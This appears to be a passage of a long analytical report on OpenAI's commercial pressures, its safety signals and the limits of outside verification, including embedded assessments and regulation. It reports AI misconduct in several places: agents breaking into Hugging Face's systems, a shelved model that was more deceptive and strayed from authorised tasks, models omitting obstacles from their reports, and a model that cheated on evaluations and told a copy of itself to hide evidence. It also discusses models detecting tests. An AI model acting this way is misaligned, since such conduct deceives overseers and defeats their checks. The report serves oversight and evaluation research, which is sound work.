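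OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales extended over twelve months) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University centre that Toner leads, estimated that OpenAI was bringing in about $13 billion a year in October 2025.

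OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. It made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Forlini puts its expected cash burn for 2026 at $45 billion, and a source told her it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that can be spent, it would last about three years at the 2026 rate.

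But OpenAI has promised to spend much more. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a tally by a small financial newsletter, puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft. Some of these amounts are upper limits that OpenAI may never reach. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that the disclosed deals will cost $614 billion by 2030 and that annual spending will peak at $184 billion in 2031, as 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. That peak is more than three and a half times OpenAI's current annualised revenue. OpenAI pays only as data centres open, so delays and cancellations would reduce the payments. Even so, the company has kept adding capacity. In August 2026 it leased a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus from a SoftBank company,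 according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

With these commitments, releasing a weak model is very expensive. OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, helped by the popularity of GPT-6, and the company expected annualised revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Then GPT-6.2 disappointed customers and growth stopped. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. Revenue pays for safety research too, but a company in this position has a strong reason to release its next good model as soon as it can.

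Secrecy protects the profit on each sale. Suppose an OpenAI model costs $2 to run per million tokens and sells for $8, leaving $6 for research and the next model. If a rival learns the method and sells an equally good model for $3, OpenAI has to match the price and keeps only $1. It must then sell six times as many tokens to raise the same amount. The costs are invented, but the example shows why delaying rivals even briefly is valuable, and why a developer with a short lead has to replace its models so often.

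### Altman on whether secrecy was necessary

Altman has played down the commercial value of having the best model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Ben Thompson asked him which would be worth more in five years, a website with a billion daily users or the most advanced model. Altman chose the website. He predicted that all but the very best models would soon be interchangeable, though he still counted leading research among the main sources of value. If he is right, OpenAI's business depends less on secret methods than on its users' habits and accounts.

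Thompson suspected that the move away from openness had been unnecessary and perhaps bad for business, and asked what purpose being so careful about releases still served. Altman accepted that OpenAI had been "too conservative in the past", but defended some caution when a developer doesn't know what will happen. He agreed that OpenAI should make models freely available. He also said OpenAI had good reasons for hiding its models' reasoning, but doing so had let DeepSeek impress people who had never seen a model reason.

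Altman's concessions were about releasing models and showing their reasoning. He didn't say that OpenAI should have kept publishing its training methods, and the open-weight models it released five months later came without a full account of how they were trained. But he admitted that some of the secrecy had helped a competitor, which makes it harder to explain all of it by profit.

### The end of the profit cap

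OpenAI once limited how much its investors could gain from this growth. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In its February 2023 essay, OpenAI presented the cap as a safeguard, because a company that could earn without limit might "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The nonprofit could also cancel what the company owed its shareholders if safety required it.

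A cap that high had no effect on everyday decisions, but it would have mattered if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, for instance by building AGI. Investors who had already reached the cap would then have gained nothing from taking another big risk, and could have lost a great deal.

OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. In May 2025, Altman had argued that a cap made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. OpenAI also had a financial reason to restructure, because SoftBank had made part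 of a large investment conditional on it.

The new structure includes a safeguard agreed with Delaware's attorney general: when directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. This rule applies to more decisions than the cap did, but the cap worked automatically, while the rule relies on directors to recognise that a profitable release is a safety question and to vote against it. The nonprofit also has a larger direct interest in the share price than before.

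The change is a clear example of competition weakening a safeguard. OpenAI made a promise meant for when the stakes became enormous, then dropped it when rivals appeared and the company needed more capital.

### How rivals responded to ChatGPT

OpenAI helped create that competition. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the Times described an internal Google presentation that included a fast track for approving AI products and a plan to reconsider how much risk the company would accept. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", referring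 to Google. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT hurried Google into releasing a product, but weaker evidence that it hurried the underlying research, because Google had already announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 and chosen not to open it to the public. But a popular release can bring more money into research. Once a chatbot had attracted a hundred million people, every large technology company could justify spending far more on the next model.

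In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten in early 2023, Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much OpenAI had shortened the time left for safety research. A year earlier, forecasters on the site Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043. They now expected it in 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, and nobody can say how much of the change was due to OpenAI. Another company would surely have released a popular chatbot before long, since the model behind ChatGPT was little better than one developers could already use.

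OpenAI did not set out to start a race with ChatGPT. Altman told Stratechery that most of his colleagues didn't expect much from it and that its success was a shock. But the effect on Google was public knowledge by February 24, 2023, when OpenAI published its essay on AGI. OpenAI named "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment, and said it would significantly change its plans if the downsides came to outweigh the benefits. It treated such a race as a future possibility, although Google, its largest rival, had just shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI released GPT-4 three weeks after the essay.

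### Saving a lead for later

The usual defence of racing is that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, so it is better for a careful company to be in front. That company needs revenue to stay there, because revenue pays for large training runs, helps it keep researchers who would otherwise leave for richer rivals, and gives it influence over industry standards and governments. When the models become really dangerous, it could slow down and use its lead for safety work.

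Alexander sets out the reasoning behind this. Suppose the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones. Pausing now would give safety researchers two more years with fairly weak models. Pausing just before AI becomes dangerous would give them the same amount of time with models that resemble the dangerous ones, so they could learn more. The careful developers should therefore keep going at full speed and pause later.

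Whether that is wise depends on how likely they are to have the lead later and to use it well. Let a month of safety work near the dangerous point be worth k times as much as a month now. Let p be the probability that the lead survives until then, and q the probability that the company, if it still has the lead, really spends it on safety. Saving the lead is better only if

p × q × k > 1

If later work is worth three times as much, and p and q are each one half, the product is 0.75, so the company should pause now.

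Alexander doubted that p was high. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, and small start-ups soon matched its image generator. Events since then support him. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 1.7 times OpenAI's. Anthropic also raised $81 billion when it went public in November. OpenAI may still be ahead of reckless developers elsewhere, but it can't pause for long without losing more ground to Anthropic.

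He also questioned the size of k. Safety researchers told him they already had more than enough to do with existing models. One thought the case for moving faster had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on, but no longer did.

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop racing and help a careful rival if that rival gets close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years. Alexander welcomed the promise but pointed out that the charter does not specify who would estimate that chance or decide which rivals count as careful. Some people think Anthropic might now qualify, but the two companies are still competing.

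Developers have sometimes used their lead time for safety, though. Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and did not release it until the public had comparable models. The delay let OpenAI release the first widely known product. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 gave defenders time to find thousands of security flaws. *The Deferral Trap*, an article from the University of Maryland, calls it unusual that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. Within weeks, CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) cited a TIME article about other restricted models, including GPT-Rosalind.

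GPT-4 is OpenAI's best early example. Altman recalled that it finished training in about August 2022 and that OpenAI originally planned to launch it in January 2023. The company spent the interval tuning the model, and more than 50 outside experts tried to find its faults. OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name in March, but Altman confirmed to Stratechery that Microsoft had already put it into Bing in February. The Bing chatbot soon became notorious for threatening its users. The public therefore first used GPT-4 about six months after training, through a partner that seems to have taken less care.

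All these delays lasted months. Nobody has yet built up a lead of a year or two and then used that time for safety work, which is the plan people give to justify racing.

### Costly signals

Outsiders can't read a company's intentions, but they can look at what it gives up. CSET applies this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to keep its word. The authors distinguish four kinds, according to how and when the sender pays:

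- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model before release.
- Sunk costs come at the start and can't be recovered, such as the price of building a testing facility.
- Installment costs continue into the future, such as submitting to regular verification.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back, as it might by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

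A cost alone is not enough, because a company might pay it for the sake of good publicity. Let c be what an action costs, b what the company gains commercially when people trust it more, and v how much it values the extra safety for its own sake. A purely commercial company acts if c is less than b. A company that also cares about safety acts if c is less than b + v. The action therefore separates the two only if

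b < c < b + v

Suppose a long system card costs $5 million to produce and reassures customers who then spend another $20 million. A company would publish it whether its motive was safety or profit. If delaying a release by six months costs $500 million and earns trust worth $100 million, only a company that values the added safety at more than $400 million would delay.

"Decoding Intentions" compares how OpenAI and Anthropic signaled their commitment to safety. OpenAI published a detailed system card with GPT-4 that disclosed many of the model's faults. Researchers appreciated it, but the paper argues that it did little to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it and led competitors to speed up or get around their safety reviews. Anthropic held Claude back and accepted the possible loss of revenue, which the paper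 classes as an installment cost and treats as a credible sign of restraint.

Toner was still on OpenAI's board when the paper came out in October 2023, and the New York Times later reported that Altman had complained to her about it. The comparison seems fair, except that nobody knew in 2022 how much money a chatbot could make, so Anthropic may not have realised how much it was giving up by holding back.

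*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that some signals are easy to fake, that the same act can mean different things in different circumstances, and that its meaning can change once companies have a reason to imitate it. For example, OpenAI drew a good deal of ridicule in 2019 when it withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. In 2026, calling a model too dangerous to release can make it sound impressive, so the claim is weaker evidence of concern about safety.

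OpenAI tried to constrain itself with the profit cap, but the cap turned out to be weak because the company could renegotiate it with its investors and face only some bad publicity.

### Six decisions and two motives

A decision is evidence about a company's motives only to the extent that one motive makes it more likely than the other does. If a safety-minded company and a commercial one would each have a 90% chance of launching a free chatbot, the launch leaves the odds between the two motives unchanged. If the chance is 80% for the safety-minded company and 40% for the commercial one, the launch doubles the odds of a safety motive. The table applies this test to six of OpenAI's decisions, assuming for simplicity that each had a single motive.

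| Decision | What a safety motive predicts | What a commercial motive predicts | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding GPT-4 for months of testing (2022–23) | Delay until testers have found and repaired the worst faults | Delay until the product is reliable, especially with no rival on sale | Weak evidence for safety; both predict some delay |
| Launching ChatGPT free (November 2022) | Let people get used to a weaker model first | Attract as many users as possible | **None: both predict it** |
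| Hiding o1's reasoning (September 2024) | Keep the reasoning honest enough to monitor, without showing users unfiltered text | Stop rivals from training on it | **None: both predict it** |
| Funding free access with advertising (2026) | Keep AI available to everyone, but avoid rewarding heavy use | Earn money from users who don't subscribe | Weak evidence for commerce |
| Saying that safety will set the pace (early September 2026) | Warn people and prepare them for delays | Reassure customers and lawmakers after an incident | **None by itself: both predict it** |
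| Shelving GPT-6.1 (late September 2026) | Cancel a model that fails alignment tests | Release it, unless its faults would drive customers away | Moderate evidence for safety |

Altman's account of the ChatGPT launch fits both a safety motive and a commercial one. OpenAI originally planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4. Altman worried that people who met GPT-4 and the chat window at the same time would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, in which a computer has to converse like a person. He therefore proposed releasing the chat window first, with the weaker GPT-3.5. This is the gradual exposure he recommended in his essay three months later. It also helped the business, because the weaker model attracted fewer users than GPT-4 would have, and OpenAI could barely keep its servers running even so.

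Advertising is harder to explain as a safety decision. In March 2025 Altman told Stratechery that he didn't like ads much and would rather take something like a 2% fee on purchases. That October, CSET noted that OpenAI's spending commitments seemed to be driving its push into advertising and shopping. By December 2026 the ads were bringing in an annualised $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The higher figure followed the Cyber Monday sales and may not last. Even $3 billion a year is less than $3 for each of the 1.1 billion users who don't pay, compared with $240 from a Plus subscriber.

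Ads help keep ChatGPT free, and Altman has always argued for wide access. But a company that sells advertising earns more when people use its product for longer. That is a poor incentive for OpenAI, which made its model flatter people by giving too much weight to what they liked in the short term. A safety-minded company might still choose ads, but it would have to take precautions that a commercial one could ignore.

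Sometimes neither motive explains a decision, as when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the US government had asked it to. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that an executive order in June 2026 had also asked companies to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. OpenAI complied with the request to limit the release but said such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The delay shouldn't count as a costly signal from OpenAI, because the decision was the government's.

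### The September statement and the cancelled model

In early September 2026, days before the wider launch of GPT-6 Astra, Altman told Axios that he expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety" from then on. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Altman said developers were "sailing in unknown waters". He also asked people to take OpenAI's word that it had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

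The statement committed OpenAI to very little, since Altman offered it as a prediction and gave no threshold that a model would have to meet. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* points out that the statement served the company's interests, because lawmakers find it harder to act against a company that warns about its own products. Four days later, Altman told the same reporter that there had never been a better time to start a company, thanks partly to Astra. Both statements benefited OpenAI, though he may well have believed them.

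OpenAI had a chance to act on the prediction before the month was over. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026) reported on September 29 that the company had withdrawn the model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had been more deceptive in tests and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

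A company with only commercial motives might have done the same. Businesses don't want an agent that misleads them or does things they haven't authorised, and a second incident like the one at Hugging Face would have been very damaging shortly before a stock market listing. OpenAI was also already selling a popular model, which made it easier to wait.

The decision probably still cost OpenAI some revenue. If revenue of $50 billion was 20% below target, the target was about $62.5 billion and the shortfall was $12.5 billion a year, or about $1 billion a month. A successful October release might have closed some of that gap, but probably not all of it, since a model with GPT-6.1's faults could have disappointed customers as badly as GPT-6.2 did. The decision therefore cost roughly $1 billion a month at most. OpenAI also couldn't have known in September how badly the next two months would go.

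Cancelling GPT-6.1 is still the best evidence in the table that safety influences OpenAI's releases, because OpenAI gave up a finished product and told the public why. The evidence would be stronger if customers would have loved the model. It is also less clear because in November, with revenue flat, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 despite finding that the new models more often left known obstacles out of their reports. Those omissions are also a form of dishonesty, though presumably a milder one, and OpenAI disclosed them.

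Holding back a model will be financially harder for OpenAI from now on, because it plans to list its shares in 2027, its growth has stalled, and its computing bills are about to rise steeply. If it cancels an unsafe model under those conditions even though the model is popular with testers, a purely commercial motive will be much harder to believe.

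## What outsiders can check without knowing the methods

OpenAI's motives would matter less if outsiders could check all its safety claims, but they can check only some. Anyone with an account can test how a released model responds to dangerous requests. To find out whether a model conceals its aims, or whether OpenAI trained it on the tests it later passed, outsiders need access that only OpenAI can give. In 2026 the company began giving a few organisations more of that access, in confidence and on terms that leave it considerable control.

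### A proof and a safety claim

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

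Outsiders can check the proof without knowing how the agents work. It is written in a form that a computer can read, so a checking program can confirm that every step follows from the ones before it, regardless of how the agents found the proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, but they can do that without following the rest of the proof.

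No program can check a claim that a model is safe, because nobody has written a formal definition of "safe" to test the model against. The claim also covers requests that no one has made yet and tools that the model does not yet have. The evidence consists of samples of the model's behaviour, so its value depends on who collected them, how, and whether the developer had trained the model to do well on those samples.

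OpenAI has tried to make safety claims more precise. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that is relevant to its safety and can be tested with evidence. The claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines several such claims and states what risk remains.

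### What a tester needs

Safety claims differ in what somebody has to see to test them.

| Example of a claim | What a tester needs | Who can test it on an OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons | The model's answers | Anyone with an account |
| The model has no hidden aims | Its reasoning traces and internal workings | OpenAI and the assessors it admits |
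| OpenAI did not train the model on the tests it passed | The training data and records | OpenAI, and outsiders to whom it shows them |

Refusal rates are the easiest thing to check. A researcher can send the model 1,000 requests for help with weapons and count the refusals. If the model refuses 980, its true refusal rate for requests of that kind is probably between 97% and 99%. The result covers only the kinds of request the researcher thought to test. It may also go out of date, because OpenAI can change the model or its filters at any time. The researcher's requests look like an attacker's, so OpenAI may close the account.

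Hidden aims are harder to test for, because a model that has them may behave well whenever it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers also examine whether the model can tell these simulations from real use, since its good behaviour is weak evidence if it can.

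Suppose a model with hidden aims would sabotage one task in twenty when it did not detect a test. A hundred independent tests would then reveal sabotage at least once with a probability of over 99%. If the model detects nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, the probability falls to about 39%. If it detects all of them, the probability is zero.

Reasoning traces help assessors because a model may write in them that it thinks somebody is testing it. OpenAI hides its exact traces from customers to make copying harder, but several organisations that tested GPT-5 could read them and look for cases in which the model underperformed on purpose, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

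METR (2026) had the same kind of access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating made it almost impossible to measure the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

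METR found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's own monitoring had found other incidents and passed them on, so the company would probably notice worse misbehaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, because it might have learned to hide them. The incidents already included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. To find out whether a later model had improved or was hiding its faults, testers would need to know what OpenAI had changed in training and how its monitors worked. METR considers this impossible in an ordinary test before release.

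Outsiders can look for signs that a developer trained a model on the tests used to evaluate it. A model that recites test questions word for word has probably seen them, and one that does much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty may have too. But establishing that a model has not seen a test requires searching the training data. OpenAI's public summary of the data for GPT-6 Astra does not help with this, because it describes most of the data by category.

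The same problem arises when a developer trains a model to behave well and then measures how well it behaves. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report scores on various alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests. Some safety claims are explicitly about training. Anthropic argues in its August 2026 risk report that the specific training processes it used were somewhat unlikely to have produced pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. Nobody can assess that argument without knowing what the processes were.

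Other claims are more about the company than the model, such as whether its monitors cover all internal use and what staff do when an alarm goes off. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It concludes that outside testers need to work inside the companies with an employee's access.

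### What developers publish

System cards are the main public source on how OpenAI's models behave, and they also summarise some tests by outsiders. But OpenAI decides what goes into them, and readers can't use them to check training details that OpenAI leaves out.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores 13 companies on how much they disclose. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and OpenAI's fell from 49 to 35, while IBM scored 95. The researchers changed the indicators and added companies between editions, so the falls don't show exactly how much less the companies disclosed. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and their models' effects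 on the world.

The index measures openness reasonably well but safety poorly. Every indicator counts for one point, whether or not it helps anyone judge a risk. A company gets no credit for what it shows a regulator in private.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires model providers to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation, which they must give to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training process and main design choices, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power used. This covers nearly everything that OpenAI declined to disclose in *GPT-4 Technical Report*. The AI Office must protect trade secrets, so OpenAI can provide the documentation without revealing it to rivals.

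Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access to the source code. Unlike outside assessors, it can fine a company that refuses. But the public cannot easily tell how well the Commission uses these powers. A regulator might hold thousands of pages of documentation that nobody there has the time or expertise to examine.

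California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals more with risk than with methods. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and describes the role of outside evaluators. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's emergency services office, and normally report serious safety incidents within 15 days. They may remove trade secrets from the public documents, but must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full versions for five years. The law does not require an outside audit.

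SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but developers usually keep secret how many operations they used. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Some of the world's strongest models may therefore have fallen outside the law's reporting duty, and outsiders who relied on the estimates would not have known.

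### Showing the evidence in confidence

Publishing a training method gives it to rivals, but a developer can show it privately to a regulator or an assessor. This could allow outside scrutiny while keeping the method secret, provided that the reviewers are competent and independent, and can either act on what they find or tell the public about it.

In 2025, OpenAI had outside assessors review its worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b. Few outsiders have the resources to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with the assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed the final experiment in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it had rejected the others.

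For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their strongest internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the developers used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one, which could include non-public information only if the companies approved it.

An outside assessment is much less convincing if the developer can block its publication. In 2025 OpenAI's contracts required assessors to get written approval before they published anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. In June 2026 OpenAI could still have legally blocked METR from publishing its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol if they depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential details, and METR did not change its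 conclusions. But it advised readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

### The embedded assessments

OpenAI went further after the Hugging Face incident had alarmed many people. On September 12, 2026, Altman followed Anthropic in promising to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, posted on November 16, named the first four organisations.

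| Assessor | What it examines | Main access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions from partway through training; relevant training data; monitoring systems; some researchers | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals | Findings as the work goes on, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
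| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, records of its work, and monitoring records | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A few models with raw reasoning traces, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | A report on released models only |

This access lets outsiders test claims that they previously could not. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One claim they will examine is that training did not reward models for subverting human control. They will see some of the training data and the records of how OpenAI intervened in training. An outsider with only the finished model could hardly begin to test that claim.

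The four arrangements are not equally independent. Goodfire studies the inner workings of neural networks, and its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of a check than the other three arrangements. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

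The publication rules are better than those of 2025. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can report that OpenAI declined.

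Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter and narrower arrangement. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is sending staff to OpenAI for six weeks from early December and accepts no payment. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about that model.

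If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so people outside management will see everything in it and have a chance to intervene. But the foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's shares, and the agreement provides no outside arbitrator who could order the company to publish a finding.

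Many safety researchers were disappointed with OpenAI's new safety program. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This would probably discourage employees from reporting problems quietly.

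OpenAI had recently fired Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a broader assessment for early 2027, though the details are not final.

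Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he agrees that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. That seems fair. Anthropic has given outside assessors more access. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of risk analysis.

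### How withheld evidence changed a reviewer's view

OpenAI's embedded assessments have not yet produced reports, but METR's work on Anthropic shows what assessors can learn from such access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. They read the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, which contained material that it had left out of the public version.

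Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

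The review was fairly light, since the reviewers saw only the report itself, and it took place before METR had staff inside Anthropic. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions. Even careful readers of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave out examples of what the monitors miss, since they could help someone evade them.

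The public and private versions of the same report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public version was accurate, but it would have told readers more if it had said the factor was about two.

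METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's fuller investigation showed the limits of confidential review. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. OpenAI makes the same safety argument for keeping its methods secret, and it is fairly convincing here, since details of how a company doubled the speed of its research would be very useful to a reckless rival. But because of the redactions,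 other scientists can't check METR's reasoning, and METR was very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, therefore thinks assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk, so an assessor who simply confirms a company's safety case adds little. Cotra would rather have assessors form their own hypotheses and look for evidence in many ways, as scientists do.

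Public evidence would also let companies copy each other's safety practices. Competitors face legal and social barriers to sharing details privately, so their researchers read each other's papers, system cards and risk reports, which seldom contain enough detail to be very useful. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from faster AI development, could help improve these practices. They could also judge the assessors. If assessors publish only their verdicts, a company can choose a friendly assessor and hardly anyone will notice.

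Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. The argument for disclosure is much stronger for evidence about monitoring and alignment than for research methods that make models more capable. OpenAI has promised to publish safety research and to "work in public" on the practical side of AI safety. Publishing detailed evidence about how well its monitors work would fit that promise and give a rival little help in building a stronger model.

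### A shared measure of capability

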